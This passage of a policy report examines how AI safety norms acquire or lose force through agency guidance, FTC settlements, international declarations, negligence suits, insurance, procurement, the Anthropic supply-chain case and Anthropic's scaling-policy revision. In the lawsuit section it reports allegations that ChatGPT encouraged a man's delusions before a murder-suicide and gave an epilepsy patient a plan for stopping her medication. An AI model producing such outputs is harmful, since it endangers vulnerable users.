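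Later cases have had mixed results. In *General Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), the D.C. Circuit struck down a guidance document because its wording purported to bind both the agency and applicants, so the judges didn't need to examine how the EPA had applied it. In 2011 the same court struck down guidance that bound the EPA's own regional directors, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2011). An environmental group had challenged that guidance, which would have let some regions avoid pollution fees. Campaigners for AI safety could make a similar argument against guidance they thought too lenient. But in 2017 the court let an agency's guidance stand because the agency didn't apply it with "unyielding rigidity", according to Ballotpedia.

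| | Repeated decisions | Published guidance |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Give companies little protection, at least in competition law | Authority must follow it or justify a departure |
| Britain | Can create a right to be consulted, and occasionally more | A clear promise can also create a legitimate expectation |
| United States | Agency may change course if it admits the change and gives reasons | A court may strike it down if the agency treats it as binding and has skipped rulemaking |

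The difference arises because EU judges worry about an authority that announces a rule and then treats a particular company worse, while American judges worry about an agency that makes law without first letting the public comment. If an authority had made 20 identical decisions under a guideline, a company in the EU could cite them as evidence that its case must be decided the same way, while a company in the United States could cite them as evidence that the guideline is really an unlawful regulation.

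An American agency can avoid this problem by making a proper regulation, though that may take years. It can also explain its exceptions and grant them consistently, as Parrillo recommends.

Whether an American AI standard can be challenged in court depends largely on which agency acts. If CAISI published a pass mark for a cyberattack test, a court would probably refuse to review the mark, because a developer whose model failed would face no legal consequence. A new federal licensing agency that automatically rejected every model below that mark would be much more open to a challenge like the one in *Appalachian Power*.

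The Commerce Department, which forced Claude Fable 5 offline, is in a stronger position than either. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the department's export-control work from the general federal law on rulemaking and court review. Developers would therefore struggle to invoke *Appalachian Power* or *Fox* against a test the department applied through export controls, though they could still bring constitutional claims. This is an inference from the statute, but it suggests that these doctrines offer developers the least protection from the agency that has so far taken the strongest action against a frontier developer.

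### The Federal Trade Commission's settlements

Since about 2002, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has built norms out of individual cases. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", but Congress has never written a general code of data security for the FTC to enforce. The agency has instead accused individual companies of protecting customers' data badly, and nearly all of them have settled. A typical settlement required the company to run a security programme and let an outside assessor check it every two years for 20 years. A company that breaks its settlement can face heavy penalties. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

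The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that these settlements had come to work much like common law, which judges build up case by case. The FTC had issued more than 170 privacy complaints by then, and very few had led to a court judgment. Lawyers studied the settlements as they would precedents, and advised other companies to avoid whatever the FTC had objected to. This was sensible advice because the FTC mostly stayed consistent with its earlier cases.

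This describes companies' behavior well, but the comparison with common law has limits. A settlement binds only the company that signed it. Companies often settle because fighting would cost more, so a settlement is poor evidence that the law required its terms. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's authority over data security against a challenge by the hotel group Wyndham. But the judges thought a company could learn little about its legal duties from the settlements, though it could learn something from the accompanying complaints.

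LabMD, a small medical testing company, refused to settle. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with information on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In 2018 another federal appeals court assumed that LabMD had acted unfairly but threw out the order because it neither required nor prohibited anything specific. A judge asked to punish a breach would have had no clear standard to apply.

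The FTC had put similar wording in dozens of settlements over well more than a decade. No court had decided whether the agency could enforce that wording, because none of the companies that agreed to it had wanted a trial. The agency responded by writing more detailed orders, with requirements such as encryption and yearly certification by a senior manager. The norm of reasonable security survived and probably became easier to follow.

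The FTC has also ordered companies to delete AI models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, and in 2021 it agreed to delete the resulting models as well as the pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms it had built with data collected unlawfully from children. A frontier developer would fear such an order far more than a $1 million fine, because a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But both companies settled, so their cases didn't test whether the FTC could impose deletion on a developer that contested it.

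The Rytr case shows how quickly the FTC can reverse a settlement. Rytr sold an AI writing tool whose uses included generating customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused it of giving customers the means to deceive people. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service for generating reviews, and the agency approved the settlement that December over two dissents. The FTC set the settlement aside on 22 December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). Andrew Ferguson, one of the dissenters, was by then chairman, and the FTC reported a vote of 2–0.

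The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains the change. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the agency to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The commissioners concluded that the 2024 complaint did not describe a violation of the law. It did not allege that Rytr knew its customers were using the reviews to deceive anyone, or even that anyone had published them. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and word processors, since people can also use those to write false advertisements.

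This argument has some merit, because a general writing tool has many honest uses. But the FTC had alleged in 2024 that some customers generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, which is more suspicious than simply buying a writing tool. The commissioners answered that the complaint still didn't connect those reviews to any deception that Rytr knew about or should have known about.

Undoing the settlement was also procedurally easy. The FTC may reopen an order whenever it thinks the public interest requires it, and the standard is no higher than for issuing the order. Rytr consented. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* described the reversal as the agency's first action under the AI Action Plan.

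The data security cases have lasted much longer, perhaps because the FTC brought them under chairs from both parties. The Rytr settlement was new and divided the commissioners from the start. For a developer trying to predict the FTC, norms that have lasted through a change of president are therefore a better guide. In December 2025, only the Rytr settlement ended, and the agency says it will still pursue companies that lie about what their AI can do.

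In July 2026 the FTC tried a more general approach, proposing a policy statement on how the ban on deception applies to AI. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains that secretly training a model to distort factual answers for ideological reasons could count as deception, while ordinary factual errors ("hallucinations") would not by themselves. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) calls this a "fairly aggressive" way to regulate models for an administration that wants less AI regulation. The proposal creates no new duties, so the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case. If the FTC adopted the statement and then treated it as settling those cases, a developer could try the argument that worked in *Appalachian Power*.

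### How practice becomes law between states

States can also bind themselves through customary international law, which requires both general, consistent practice and acceptance that the law demands it, known as *opinio juris*. Without that acceptance, diplomatic courtesies that states regularly observe would become legal duties.

The International Court of Justice applied both requirements in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969). Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed between themselves and West Germany along a line equally distant from each country's coast. A 1958 treaty contained this method, but West Germany hadn't ratified it. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the method had become binding on everyone because so many countries used it, and they could cite about 15 examples.

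The court rejected the argument by 11 votes to 6. Many of the countries in the examples had joined the treaty or were about to, so they may have been following it. No evidence showed that the others had used the method because they felt legally obliged to, and they might have found it convenient. The court accepted that custom can form quickly, but only if practice in that time is extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule especially affects.

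In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the modern approach to identifying customary international law in 16 conclusions. Evidence that states accept a practice as law can include official statements, legal opinions, court decisions and, in some circumstances, a state's failure to object. A resolution of an international organisation can't create a customary rule by itself. Companies' conduct doesn't count as practice that creates custom, though it may help in assessing what states do. So even if every frontier developer tested its models before release, that alone wouldn't oblige states to require testing. A state that persistently objects while a rule is forming can also avoid being bound by it.

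### Why the AI declarations are not evidence of custom

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway backed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report of a statement by the Canadian prime minister's office, lists ten companies that also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models, to accept responsibility and accountability, and to develop information sharing and early warning systems. According to BetaKit, the companies also agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong.

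The call is at most weak evidence of general practice. Only six states have signed it, and neither the United States nor China, home to most of the leading developers, is among them. Ten companies have also signed, but not Google or Meta. The companies' signatures may matter commercially, but they don't count as state practice.

It is even weaker evidence that states accept a legal duty. Signatories can promise to build a common framework without believing that international law already requires one. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions. The lack of sanctions isn't decisive, since states accept plenty of international law that is hard to enforce. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, gave a clearer sign after joining the meeting, when she stressed that states could take different approaches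 to monitoring models, which would be an odd thing to say about a common legal duty.

Twenty-two political leaders used stronger language in a September 2026 call, which included a demand for mandatory testing before release. The leaders of Germany, Australia and Singapore backed it, but Hindustan Times (2026) found no American, Chinese, British or French signature. The call also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and bring governments together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. But people who ask for a rule usually believe they don't have one yet, so the stronger language is, if anything, evidence against an existing custom.

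The statement from the February 2025 Paris summit, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, explicitly described the commitments from the earlier Bletchley and Seoul summits as "voluntary". The United States and Britain declined to sign even that statement. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quotes a British spokesperson who complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance".

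A custom could still grow from these declarations, but many states, including those with frontier developers, would have to start requiring tests and say they were doing so because international law obliged them to. A treaty would be more direct, because it binds the states that ratify it without anyone having to prove a custom.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

A technical number can also guide how inspectors treat countries without itself being a rule of international law. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium.

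The 8 kg figure seems to go back to a 1967 report by experts advising the UN Secretary-General, and the IAEA adopted it in the 1970s on the advice of its own safeguards experts. It includes an allowance for material lost in manufacturing. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement makes the timely detection of missing "significant quantities" the aim of inspections but doesn't give a number. The agency lists the number in a glossary that it says has no legal status.

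Inspectors use the number to help decide how often to visit, how many items to measure and how large a discrepancy they need to be able to detect. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors can't rely on the plant's accounts alone and also need cameras and seals.

Critics have long thought the figure too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and in 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, proposed cutting the figure to 1 kg. The IAEA has kept it at 8 kg, probably in part because a lower figure would require more inspections and more precise measurements. Like the 10^26 threshold in American AI laws, it remains in use even though the circumstances in which it was chosen have changed.

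The IAEA can give force to a number with no legal status because its power to inspect comes from binding agreements with about 180 countries. It can also report to the UN Security Council a country that breaks its agreement. No treaty gives an international body similar access to AI developers. If the countries behind the Paris Call agreed on a threshold for dangerous models, they would have no common inspectorate to apply it. The AI Office comes closest, but it acts only under EU law.

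## How courts, insurers and customers enforce a norm

Courts, insurers and customers can enforce a norm even if no regulator does. If a developer ignores the norm, an injured person can sue, an insurer can refuse cover, and a customer can buy from someone else. They can do this without an AI statute, and even if the developer never agreed to the norm.

### The parts of a negligence claim

In the United States, someone injured by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence. The plaintiff has to prove four things:

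1. The developer owed the plaintiff a duty of reasonable care.
2. The developer breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable developer would have taken. The level of caution the court expects is the standard of care.
3. The breach caused the injury, and the developer could have foreseen an injury of that kind.
4. The plaintiff suffered a harm that the law compensates, usually physical injury or damage to property.

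The duty is fairly easy to establish. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that developers already owe this duty to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, including people who never used the model. The fourth requirement, the right kind of injury, excludes some serious harms. If a model helped someone mislead voters, for example, it would be hard to find a plaintiff with such an injury.

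Custom, meaning what firms in an industry ordinarily do, matters mostly to the question of breach. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was badly cut when his glass shower door shattered. Landlords had commonly used safety glass for years, and New York's highest court held that a jury could treat this custom as evidence that his landlord should have used it too. The jury still had to decide whether the custom was reasonable.

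The best-known case on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast in 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather reports that would have sent them into harbour. The tugs' owners argued that tugs weren't generally expected to carry radios. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

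Hand noted that some tugs had radios and others didn't, and he thought the owners who had bought them were right and the rest were too slack. The case is often summarised as a court condemning a universal practice, but the mixed practice Hand described is a closer match for frontier AI, where some developers run a test and others don't.

Receivers were also cheap compared with a barge full of coal. In a 1947 case, Hand turned this kind of comparison into a formula. A firm is negligent if it omits a precaution and

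B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Juries rarely see the formula, but it is a useful summary of the reasoning.

### Applying the tugboat case to AI tests

Courts generally treat a departure from safety customs as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Suppose all of a developer's rivals test whether their models can write computer worms, but the developer skips the test. A criminal then uses the developer's model to make a worm that destroys a hospital's machines. The developer would need a good explanation for skipping the test, such as evidence that its model was much weaker than the others.

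Causation would be harder for the hospital to prove. It must show that the test would probably have prevented the attack. If there was an 80% chance that the test would have revealed the danger, and a 60% chance that the developer would then have added an effective safeguard, the combined chance is 48%. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that causation is more than 50% likely, so the hospital would lose. The developer could also argue that the criminal would have used a rival's model instead.

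Courts also often excuse a company when a criminal misuses its product in a way it couldn't have foreseen. Frontier developers would struggle to claim that they couldn't have foreseen cyberattacks, since they publish frameworks warning of them. But state courts have disagreed about when gun makers are liable for shootings, and they may disagree about AI developers too.

Now suppose another developer does run the usual test, giving its model ten attempts at a simulated attack. In the earlier example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time, sixty attempts instead of ten cut the chance of missing the danger by about 55 percentage points. If the fifty extra attempts cost $100,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has this ability and will cause $1 billion of damage that the developer could have prevented, their expected benefit is

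0.001 × 0.55 × $1 billion = $550,000.

On these invented numbers, the developer was negligent even though it did what everyone else did. In a real case, experts for each side would dispute every figure. The plaintiff would also have to show that the longer test was available at the time. If the whole industry switched to sixty attempts after the accident, a court might accept the change as evidence that a longer test was possible, but not as evidence that a reasonable developer would already have used it.

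Developers' own policies can also count against them. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) finds that courts may treat a company's departure from its own safety practice as evidence of negligence if the departure increased the risk. But a company doesn't automatically owe outsiders a legal duty to keep every promise it makes. Outsiders usually have to show that someone relied on the promise or that the company made the danger worse.

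Violating a safety statute can be stronger evidence of negligence than breaking an informal norm, and sometimes proves breach by itself, but the violation has to be connected to the careless act. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued an unlicensed medical practitioner, and New York's highest court held that the missing licence didn't show he had treated her carelessly. A developer that published its framework late, in violation of a state law, could similarly argue that the delay didn't show carelessness. Its defence would be weaker if it had skipped a legally required test meant to prevent the harm the plaintiff suffered.

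### Whether voluntary AI standards already have legal force

Two voluntary standards come up often in this debate, though neither sets a limit on how dangerous an AI system's abilities may be. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is general guidance on identifying, measuring and managing risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and a company can have an auditor certify that it complies.

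*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) claims that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through negligence law. It argues that American courts ask what is reasonable, not merely what is common, so a framework like NIST's may have legal weight even though no statute requires it. It cites the tugboat case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a court held tug owners liable for not having working radios, even though carrying them was not yet standard practice.

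That case only partly supports them. It shows that following an industry's usual practice may not be enough, but not that a court would adopt NIST's framework as its measure of reasonable care. By the same reasoning, a developer that had fully followed the framework could still lose.

Hurwitz and Lu think that AI standards have arrived too early to define the duty of care. In the reported American decisions they surveyed on older technologies, complying with a standard almost never settled a case, and failing to comply rarely did so by itself. Custom is persuasive largely because it contains lessons from experience, which AI standards lack. Railway companies, by contrast, developed standards for brakes and couplings over decades of accidents before Congress made some of them compulsory.

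Courts have other reasons to be cautious. They often defer to doctors about what good doctors do, but AI engineers aren't a licensed profession with its own disciplinary system. A standard written for a hospital that uses a model may also give little guidance on what the model's developer should have done. Hurwitz and Lu therefore expect standards to matter mainly as evidence. An expert witness might use NIST's framework to explain what competent testing looks like, and the judge would decide whether the expert had applied it properly.

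Their survey covers a fairly small sample of cases and leaves out the many disputes that companies settle privately. They also used ChatGPT to help research and draft the article, which is a reason to check its citations before relying on them. But their main finding fits the tugboat case and a long line of later decisions.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because both expect juries to hear about these standards. Hurwitz and Lu probably have the better account of what a court would decide. Kierans and colleagues may still be right that the standards affect companies, because a developer's lawyers must advise it long before any court rules, and few would want to explain to a jury in a wrongful-death case why their client ignored a framework that its rivals followed.

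### What courts had decided by December 2026

Many of the relevant rulings decide only whether a case may continue. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a claim at the start, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. A plaintiff whose claim passes this stage hasn't proved that the developer was careless.

| Case | Step reported | Finding on liability |
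|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Judge let key claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties reportedly settled in January 2026 | None |
| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI | Judge let a federal suit continue beside a state one in April 2026 | None |
| Florida State University shooting suits v. OpenAI | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss amended claims in November 2026 | None |
| Wan family v. OpenAI | Parents sued in October 2026 | None |
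| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Jury verdict in August 2025 | Tesla partly liable, for a defective product |

In *Garcia*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had become attached to a companion chatbot. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech that would block the claims. The case settled before the court decided whether the company had taken reasonable care.

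The Soelberg ruling was even more limited. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions, and the two estates sued separately. OpenAI argued that the federal case duplicated the state one. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge decided only that the cases were different enough for both to go ahead.

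Future plaintiffs may have difficulty overcoming the defences OpenAI has raised in the Florida cases. OpenAI argues that it isn't liable for a third party's crime and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The second argument matters because many states let people sue over a defective product without proving carelessness in the ordinary way. OpenAI repeated its request for the claims to be rejected in late November, after the victims' families and survivors had amended their suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

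In another case, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denied ChatGPT had caused it and blamed his "misuse" of the service, including breaches of its terms. That defence may be weak if the company could foresee that distressed teenagers would break the terms.

The Wan family's case draws most directly on a developer's own norms. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Under those rules, users can't override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less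 authority. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firmer safeguard.

This is a clever way to show that a precaution was feasible, but it doesn't show that the precaution was reasonable. A model that refused to discuss any prescription might deprive many patients of useful information. The parents would have a stronger argument for a narrower rule against helping someone stop a vital drug without a doctor. OpenAI hadn't answered the suit when IBTimes UK reported on it, and the allegations are unproven.

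Tesla's case did reach a verdict, with a jury ordering the company to pay more than $240 million over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system. Tesla had wanted to cite an engineering standard that classifies levels of automation, to show that its system required the driver's full attention. The judge allowed this over the plaintiffs' objection, but Tesla still lost. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat AI standards in roughly this way, although the standard Tesla cited was not a safety standard and the case did not involve frontier models.

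As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a frontier developer negligent, but the number of suits is growing. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more against OpenAI. Lawsuits can change a company's practices without a ruling. Thubron reports that after the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18.

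### Statutes that reward a recognised framework

A legislature can make compliance with a voluntary standard a defence, which gives the standard more weight than a court would. Texas did this in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act prohibits several intentional uses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage people to harm themselves. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised risk framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify, though the Act doesn't name it.

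The Texas defence offers less protection than it appears to. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, so the defence applies only to the state's claims, not to an injured person's negligence suit. The Act also mostly covers deliberate wrongdoing, which a company with a working risk programme is unlikely to commit.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which concerned discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending, had a similar defence. A company that found and corrected a violation could escape liability if it otherwise followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The defence never took effect, because legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then in May replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations and human review, and appears to drop the defence. A company that had paid for ISO certification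 mainly to get Colorado's protection would have wasted some of that money.

Under Ohio's 2018 law on data breaches, a business that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's, has a defence when customers sue it for failing to protect their data. An equivalent law for frontier AI would give developers a much stronger reason to adopt a standard than the Texas Act does. But it would also protect a developer that carefully followed a poor standard, which is what the tugboat case was meant to prevent.

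### How insurers and buyers set conditions

Many businesses need liability insurance before a landlord, lender or client will deal with them. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, released generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. If an insurer adds the broadest version, the policy doesn't cover a business whose chatbot, say, gives advice that injures a customer.

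A business affected by the exclusion may have to buy separate AI cover, and the new insurer can demand evidence of testing, even though the exclusion itself doesn't require any safety practice. Armilla, a start-up that began offering such cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses a model before insuring it. The policy pays for certain losses if the model later performs worse than it did in the assessment. A supplier whose model fails the assessment may lose customers who need insurance, even if no regulator has reviewed the model.

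Insurers have pushed other industries to manage risk beyond the legal minimum. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly consider how well operators do this. Good records could reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get.

But insurers are better suited to enforcing norms about frequent, moderate losses than about catastrophes. They can learn from thousands of claims over wrong answers, but they have no claims record for AI-assisted biological attacks. And an insurer that covers at most $25 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. In nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with this gap between coverage and possible losses by capping the industry's liability.

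A large buyer can impose a norm more directly by writing it into the contract. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies buying large language models to obtain, among other things, an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. Earlier that year, AI companies had released models without cards and kept selling them, but a company that wants federal business now has a commercial reason to prepare one.

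Contract terms can also enforce norms unrelated to safety. The same instructions implement an order by President Trump that requires federally purchased models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. If a company breaks these terms, an agency can cancel its contract and charge it the cost of removing the model. A buyer with this much power can enforce any norm it chooses, and can also punish a supplier for following one.

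### The defence department and Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms of use for national security customers but kept two limits. The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, couldn't use Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, which would prevent suppliers from setting their own limits.

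Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, from the court record, that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its products removed within 180 days.

A customer that dislikes a contract can normally stop buying. The designation also let the department stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department, so Anthropic stood to lose sales to those companies too.

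Hegseth had acted under two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases, which had opposite results. The table is based on Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

| | Federal court in California, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk under the statute | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
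| Whether the supplier must have a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Why the court thought the department had acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation invalid, with a permanent injunction | Exclusion upheld by two votes to one |

The D.C. Circuit judges only had to decide whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and they deferred to him on national security. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents they relied on. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it wouldn't answer, and Anthropic had complained that a possible military operation would break its terms. The department feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought this statute, like the other statute, required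 malicious intent.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic's training might constrain what the department could do with the model. This reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, since every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also suggests that the government could use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do.

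The department doesn't want a private company to decide which lawful operations it may carry out, and an unexpected refusal in combat could be dangerous. These are real concerns, but the department could have addressed them by buying from someone else. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former national security officials argued that the department had announced its decision first and supplied the reasons later. They also warned that developers would hesitate to adopt safeguards if the department could punish them for any it disliked.

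That warning is a prediction by supporters of Anthropic's request for a rehearing, but it fits the earlier model of why firms follow a norm. A developer considering a limit on military use can now count a documented refusal, and the loss in that case was large. Anthropic kept its two limits, so the department hasn't eliminated the norm, but it has made the norm riskier for others to adopt.

The exclusion remained in force in November 2026, while Anthropic sought a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case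 because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

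## How companies and governments abandon a norm

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his contract terms, the company published a new safety policy that dropped its promise to pause training. The two events seem unrelated. Anthropic's main reason for the change was that its competitors might not keep similar promises.

### How one departure spreads

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied choices of this kind, whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people make the same choice. Each person has a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before it is worthwhile for that person to join them. This threshold is called k here to distinguish it from the unrelated capability thresholds in safety frameworks.

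Suppose five developers each keep a costly safeguard, such as a month of outside testing, only if at least k of the other four keep it. Their values of k are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and at first all five keep it. Then the firm with k = 0, whose decision didn't depend on the others, drops the safeguard for an unrelated reason, such as a change of owner.

1. Each remaining firm now sees three others with the safeguard. The firm with k = 4 drops it.
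2. Each remaining firm sees two others. The firm with k = 3 drops it.
3. Each remaining firm sees one other. The firm with k = 2 drops it.
4. The firm with k = 1 is alone, so it drops the safeguard too.

If the values are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 instead, the same exit leads no other firm to drop the safeguard. Each remaining firm still sees three others with the safeguard, and none needs more than two to keep its own.

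The effect of an exit also depends on which firm leaves. With values from 0 to 4, no others follow if the firm with k = 4 leaves, because each remaining firm needs at most three others to keep the safeguard. If the firm with k = 2 leaves, two others follow. The most damage occurs when the firm with k = 0 leaves, since it had seemed willing to keep the safeguard on its own.

In *Threshold Models Revised*, Macy and Evtushenko credit Granovetter with shifting attention from people's average interest in acting to how that interest is distributed. Five firms with k = 2 have the same average as five firms with values from 0 to 4, but the first group would survive any two exits. A survey of developers' average support for a safeguard could therefore miss how fragile the safeguard is.

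The model leaves out a lot. A firm can cut a month of testing to a week without abandoning it, and a large developer puts more pressure on the others by abandoning the norm than a small one does. Firms have to find out what their rivals are doing, so a false rumour could start a collapse. A firm that expects a collapse might abandon the norm before it begins. A law or a major customer can also make a firm keep following the norm whatever its rivals do, which in effect sets its k to 0. Nobody has measured k for any AI developer, although developers' frameworks contain some hints.

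### What Anthropic changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the promise in version 2.2 (2025) with a narrower one.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pause if a new model matches one that needs stronger security, until that security is in place | Delay "highly capable" models if Anthropic has a significant lead, or until it matches rivals that all have strong safety measures |
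| Released models | Withdraw a model if even temporary safeguards can't reduce the risk enough | No equivalent promise |
| A careless rival | Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but would admit the overall risk | No promise to delay |
| Cyberattacks | Keep testing, and decide on a threshold later | Not among the listed thresholds |
| Public reports | Summaries of tests and safeguards when it releases a model | A risk report every three to six months, and public safety goals |

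A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The promises to delay therefore don't cover a less capable model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections for such models.

The new promises also don't cover the case where a company would lose the most by pausing. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about to build highly capable models, and one of the rivals is careless. Anthropic hasn't promised to delay in this case, because it has no lead and its rivals don't all have strong safety measures. A promise that depends on every rival is like having k = 4 in the five-firm example.

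Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk. Until then, Anthropic had to keep them. Under version 3.0, it has to delay only if it has strong evidence about where its rivals stand, and it admits that it often won't have enough information. Anthropic can therefore carry on when the evidence is poor, whereas the old policy favoured keeping the safeguard.

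Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it sounded. Anthropic had already put in place the security measures mentioned in the pause clause in May 2025. It had left the next level of safeguards largely undefined, so it was unclear exactly what would end a future pause. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy with its board's approval, and it then did.

The change on cyberattacks was smaller, because version 2.2 had only committed Anthropic to consult experts, run tests and record important results. The four thresholds in version 3.0 cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. They don't cover cyberattacks, and they drop the nuclear and radiological weapons that the old thresholds included. When Anthropic makes a decision about cyberattacks, such as the one to restrict Mythos Preview, outsiders now have no written promise to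 check it against.

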